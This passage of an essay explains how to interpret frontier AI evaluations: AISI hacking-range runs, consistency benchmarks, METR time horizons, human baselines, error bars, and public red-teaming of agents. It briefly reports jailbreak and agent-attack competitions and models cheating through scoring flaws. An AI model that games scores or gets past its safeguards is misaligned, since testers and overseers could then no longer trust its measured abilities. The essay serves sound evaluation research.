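| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 | 76% | 42.6 hours | $429 |

Counting only completed runs makes a slight difference. EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026) explains that an unrelated infrastructure problem stopped GPT-6 Astra's twelfth run. Counting that run as a failure would lower the model's bound to 66%. The "five hours" in Constantin's headline is accurate but describes one run, which took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost about $50. The median run took nearly three times as long.

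AISI listed many limitations, and Zorz reports them in detail. Four of them made the task easier than a real attack on a well-defended company:

- Nobody was defending the network. Automatic protection software ran on the computers, but no security team, human or AI, responded to the attack.
- AISI had switched off the models' safeguards, which normally make them refuse to help with hacking.
- AISI had also turned off a Windows feature that protects stored passwords, because it didn't work well in the simulation.
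- A setup error in the router let the models fake connections that seemed to come from inside the network. They could reach protected internal services without first breaking into the company's outward-facing computers.

The simulated network differed from real ones in other ways that could have made it easier or harder to attack. It was small and used no cloud services, unlike most companies' networks. It also had no real users or neglected old systems, which often give attackers an easy way in. AISI thinks better software around the models, a larger budget or a human guide could have improved the models' results.

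The test supports the claim that, with safeguards off and no one responding, these models can find and follow a route through a small, carefully built network that its designers did not put there. It doesn't show that they could do this to a company whose security team has 15 hours to notice them. It also doesn't show that they could have got in from outside, because the setup error let them skip that step. AISI itself notes in *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) that the test doesn't show what a member of the public could do with the released models.

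The result still matters a great deal, because attackers choose their targets and many companies have no one watching their network at night. The lack of defenders therefore weakens the result less than the missing heroes weakened OpenAI's Dota 2 matches, since a program that can't play 100 of the heroes hasn't mastered the game. An attacker who can't break into well-guarded companies can still rob the others. The setup error can't fully explain the result either, since GPT-5.6 Sol failed every attempt on the same range.

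OpenAI has a "Critical" threshold for hacking ability, which a model can meet in two ways. It can develop working exploits for unknown flaws in "many hardened real-world critical systems" without human help, or it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets when given only a high-level goal. AISI said its results support OpenAI's view that both models meet the threshold. The results are fairly good evidence for the second way, though they come from only one target, and much weaker evidence for the first.

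A perfect record on one network also doesn't show that a model has mastered hacking. The security company Irregular worked with OpenAI to test GPT-6 Astra on a broad set of challenges that use real systems. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model solved 86 of the 226 challenges (38%), while GPT-5.6 Sol solved 34. Both tests showed a large improvement over the older model, but only the broader one showed the newer model's limits.

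### Right once and right every time

Most benchmark scores are typical-case measurements, because they give the share of questions a model answers correctly on a single try. Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026), in *Humanity's First Exam*, describe a benchmark from Google that measures how consistently models answer easy questions. They built it as follows:

1. They wrote questions that people can answer with common sense or by looking at a picture, such as how many coffee mugs have no steam rising from them. They kept a question only if at least one of five leading models got it wrong at least once in four tries.
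2. For each question they wrote variants that changed the names, order or layout but required the same skill. Each variant also had to defeat some model at least once.
3. Four people tried each original question without tools. The researchers removed questions that fewer than three people solved, then checked the rest for ambiguity and wrong answers.
4. This left 136 families of four closely related questions, or 544 in all. Each of 18 models then answered every question six times.

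The main score estimates how often a model would answer all four questions in a family correctly on four tries each, which is 16 correct answers in a row. If c of the six answers to a question are correct, the chance that four of them drawn at random are all correct is:

C(c,4) / C(6,4)

A model that answers a question correctly in five of six tries has a single-try accuracy of 83%, but it scores only 5/15, or 33%, on this measure. The family's score is the product of the results for the four questions.

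The five best models answered 96% to 98% of questions correctly on a single try. On the stricter measure they averaged 85.8%, ranging from 80.5% for Gemini 4 Carbon to 92.4% for GPT-6.2 Astra.

That drop is smaller than chance alone would produce. GPT-6.2 Astra was right 97.8% of the time, so if its mistakes were random, it would have answered all 16 questions in a family correctly only about 70% of the time (0.978¹⁶). Its mistakes cluster on the same few questions, which it gets wrong nearly every time. It answered 97.9% of questions correctly at least once in four tries and 97.5% correctly all four times. Testers therefore learn almost nothing about this model's weaknesses by repeating a question, but they can find weaknesses by rewording it.

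Different models often fail on the same wording. In one family of four questions, 15 of the 18 models failed the same variant. Of the 108 answers to that variant, 78 were wrong, compared with 11 wrong answers for the other three questions combined. Similarly, several Go programs misjudged rings.

The stricter score is best read as a measure of GPT-6.2 Astra's reliability on known kinds of blind spot. It doesn't measure the worst case, because nobody searched for questions that would defeat this model in particular, and a determined search would probably find families of questions on which it does far worse. Everyday requests are probably easier than the test questions, since every one of those had already fooled some model, so the score doesn't represent typical use.

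It also can't show that models are less reliable than people. A single person got 90.8% of the original questions right, less than the best models. If people's errors were independent, someone with that accuracy would give 16 correct answers in a row only about 21% of the time. Kelly and colleagues didn't test people on the variants or give them repeated tries, so the real figure is unknown. People and models did fail in different places. People did best on questions about pictures, while misreading pictures caused 73% of the models' wrong answers.

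### Who the people were

A claim that a model "beats humans" means that it beat particular people, who had a certain amount of time and motivation. Under *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for tests of chemical and biological risks, developers should describe their human baseline, the measured performance of people on the same task. They should state how many people took part, what qualifications they had, how they were recruited, what resources they could use and how their test differed from the model's. Developers without a human baseline should explain why and offer another comparison, such as expert judgement or earlier models' scores.

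A large group of participants doesn't help much if these details are missing. *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales* (2026) discusses a benchmark taken by 189 US and UK residents aged 19 to 78. The data contained no information about individuals, so researchers couldn't compare a model with any particular group, such as graduates.

The research organisation METR has made human performance the basis of its best-known measurement, the time horizon. This is the length of task, in human working time, that a model can complete half the time. Kwa and colleagues describe the method:

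1. METR pays professionals in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, with about five years of experience on average, to attempt a set of tasks. They earn bonuses for succeeding and for being faster than others.
2. The length of a task is the geometric mean of the successful attempts. If one person takes an hour and another takes four, the length is √(1 × 4) = 2 hours.
3. Each model attempts each task several times, and a program scores each attempt as a success or a failure.
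4. METR fits a curve to the results, which one can write as:

chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^β)

Here t is the length of the task, h is the model's time horizon, and β determines how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the model's chance of success is 50%. The formula has the same shape as the Elo formula, with the task in place of the opponent.

This measurement depends heavily on who is timed. METR gave its contractors five real problems from its own code, and they took 5 to 18 times as long as the staff who maintained it. One fix took a maintainer 5 minutes and a contractor 81. The models' success rates fitted the contractors' times better than the maintainers'. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* therefore advises readers to think of a two-hour task as two hours' work for a new hire, not for someone who knows the project.

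Pay also affects how hard people try. Kwa and colleagues admit that their payment scheme encouraged people to guess quickly or give up, because they could earn more by moving on to another task. Fitting the same curve to the people gives them a time horizon of only about 1.5 hours, although METR paid them for up to eight hours on a task. Many of DeepStack's poker opponents also had little reason to keep trying.

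A LessWrong post, *Claude now has a horizon of 444 billion minutes(!)*, shows how much comparisons with people can depend on the assumed level of human performance. The figure in its title is over 800,000 years. But if well-motivated people could do about twice as well as METR's testers on the longest tasks, one estimate for Claude Opus 4.5 falls to 35.9 minutes. The estimated date when models match people moves much less, from early to late 2026. The author agrees that METR needs better human baselines.

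### Repeated runs and honest error bars

According to METR (2026), its task set had about 230 tasks in March 2026, and models typically attempted each one eight times. That makes about 1,800 attempts per model, but they provide far fewer independent pieces of evidence, because the tasks belong to about 80 families of similar problems, and a model that can solve one crossword can probably solve the next.

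Repeated attempts at the same task also often give the same result. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, METR found that GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at about a third, and had mixed results on the rest. Running GPT-5 a hundred times on each task would barely improve the estimate of its time horizon, and adding new tasks would help much more.

Kwa and colleagues account for this in their error bars. They draw task families at random from the set, then tasks within each family, then attempts at each task, and recalculate the time horizon from that sample. Repeating this 10,000 times shows how much the estimate depends on which tasks were in the set. The significance calculation for Libratus, by contrast, treated all the poker hands as independent.

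Estimates of a frontier model's capability can be very uncertain. METR estimated that Claude Opus 4.6 had a time horizon of about 12 hours, with a 95% range from 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra (2026) explains in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that METR's task set has few very long tasks, and that the times people need for those are often guesses. The model could also do nearly all the tasks, so there were too few failures to locate its limit precisely. METR now warns on its website that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable.

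Equal steps on this scale don't mean equal progress either. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed results from 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that tasks between 2 and 30 minutes long are almost equally hard for AI. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

A time horizon also depends on the required success rate. Kwa and colleagues found that models' 80% horizons were four to six times shorter than their 50% horizons. If the ratio is five, then β is about 0.86, and the formula makes the 99% horizon roughly 200 times shorter than the 50% one. A model with a 12-hour horizon would then be 99% reliable only on tasks of about three and a half minutes. METR doesn't publish 99% figures, because measuring them properly would take many more tasks. This calculation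 extrapolates far beyond the data, but it gives some idea of how much shorter a task may need to be for a model to complete it reliably rather than half the time.

Small samples cause the most trouble when people rank models. On AISI's hardest hacking puzzles, GPT-5.5 passed 71.4% and Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview passed 68.6%. AISI said the gap was within the margin of error, but ProPakistani ranked GPT-5.5 ahead in its headline, *GPT 5.5 Reportedly Ahead of Anthropic’s Hyped Up Mythos in Cybersecurity Test* (2026).

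*Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts* reports that, on an earlier AISI range, a newer version of Mythos Preview succeeded in 6 of 10 attempts and an older version in 3 of 10. The newer version may well be better, but if the two were equally good, it would still finish at least that far ahead by chance about 18% of the time.

### Letting outsiders attack

Developers mostly test their models against attacks they already know about. OpenAI says Astra refuses 91.5% of the requests in its set of jailbreaks, which are attempts to trick a model into giving forbidden help with hacking. GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59%. Astra does better in the typical case, but an attacker will look for a request among the other 8.5%, or for a trick that isn't in the set. OpenAI also uses automated attackers to search for jailbreaks that work on nearly any request, which comes closer to testing the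 worst case.

Open competitions bring more people and ideas to testing. In 2025 the security company Gray Swan invited the public to attack 22 AI agents, which are models that can use tools such as email or a database. Participants made 1.8 million attempts to get the agents to break their rules, for example by revealing private data. More than 60,000 of those attempts succeeded.

Only about 3% of the attacks worked, but a determined opponent could still win reliably, as in OpenAI Five's public games. When the organisers reused successful attacks as a benchmark, nearly every agent broke most of its rules within 10 to 100 tries.

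Public testing also misses some weaknesses. It took a specially trained program to find the ring attack that Kellin Pelrine used against KataGo. A good test would therefore combine outsiders with automated attackers, pay for successful attacks, and leave the system unchanged long enough for people to build on each other's discoveries.

### Why danger is easier to show than safety

One success may be enough to show that a model can do something dangerous. The Zero Energy runs are good evidence of danger despite all the restrictions, because the models only need to succeed under some conditions that an attacker could plausibly find. Safety is a worst-case claim, so showing it requires evidence about every condition and opponent the model might face.

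A success still needs checking. If the setup error had given the models the password itself, the runs would have shown very little. Models also sometimes cheat by exploiting a flaw in the scoring, which METR calls a reward hack. METR uses language models, keyword searches and manual checks to find suspicious runs, which several people then review.

Failures are harder to interpret. If a model fails ten times out of ten, its true success rate could still be as high as 26%, by the same method as before. At that rate, an attacker who ran it ten more times would have a 95% chance of succeeding at least once. The testers may also have missed an ability the model has, for example by giving it poor tools, too little time or unclear instructions.

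METR tries to reduce this risk by adjusting the tools around a model on a small set of practice tasks before the real test. It also checks afterwards whether the test's limits held the model back. These steps make a failure more informative, but testers usually can't prove that somebody else couldn't do better with the same model. GPT-5.6 Sol's failures on Zero Energy show that it was weaker than its successors under AISI's conditions, but a skilled attacker might still get through with its help.

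OpenAI followed this reasoning with Astra when it announced, before releasing the model, that it "cannot rule out" the Critical level. That is a much weaker claim than saying the model had reached that level, but it is the right one to act on if a mistake could have very serious consequences. Almost nothing can be ruled out completely, though, so a developer also needs to say how much failed effort would count as reassuring.

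### Are games a poor guide?

One could object that games are a poor guide to testing frontier models. Go has fixed rules, a clear winner and opponents who both want to win. A frontier model does thousands of kinds of work, much of which has no agreed score, and its developer may replace it within weeks. AISI moved away from game-like tests. *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI* (Ghanem, 2025) explains that the usual hacking puzzles were too simple and unrealistic and didn't represent defensive monitoring well.

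The objection is right that some of the tools don't carry over. Researchers could calculate the exploitability of a poker strategy because they knew every legal move, but nobody can list everything an attacker might say to a chatbot. Many important abilities also can't be scored like a game. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues describe these abilities as "getting harder to measure" in METR's November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026).

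That update added tasks that depend on judgement. In one, models designed new AI evaluations, none of which METR's staff considered useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. A programming contest would not have revealed either weakness.

Rapid change is also a problem because tests stop being informative. GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a hacking benchmark, but 39.0% on a version that OpenAI rebuilt with flaws from the previous three months, according to noze's *GPT-6 Astra*. The old flaws may have been easier, or the model may have read about them in training. Zero Energy took five months to build, and the models solved it the first time AISI tested them on it.

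But fast change makes the basic lessons more important. If a model is replaced every few weeks, a report that doesn't identify the exact version is soon useless. KataGo also kept changing, and researchers had to attack each repaired version to find out whether the repair had worked. The lack of fixed rules makes the lessons more important too. Observers misread the matches even though anyone could look up the rules and count the games. Open-ended tasks have more hidden conditions to overlook, so games are better seen as the easy case.

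The objection does limit the comparison. The matches are a guide to what a reader needs to know before drawing any conclusion from a test score, but not to which abilities to test or how dangerous a given score is.

### What an evaluation report should disclose

- **System:** the exact version, its tools and settings, the test dates, and whether its safeguards were on.
- **Conditions:** what the test left out, any setup errors, and whether each probably helped or hindered the model.
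- **Runs:** the number of attempts, including interrupted ones, and the time and cost of a typical run as well as the best.
- **Uncertainty:** error bars that allow for similar tasks and repeated attempts.
- **Consistency:** how often the model succeeds every time, including on reworded versions of the task.
- **People:** their number, qualifications, recruitment, pay, time and tools, or the reason for having no human comparison.
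- **Effort:** how the testers tried to draw out the model's abilities, and who searched for weaknesses, for how long and with what access.
- **Checks:** how the testers looked for cheating, and whether outsiders can read the logs.
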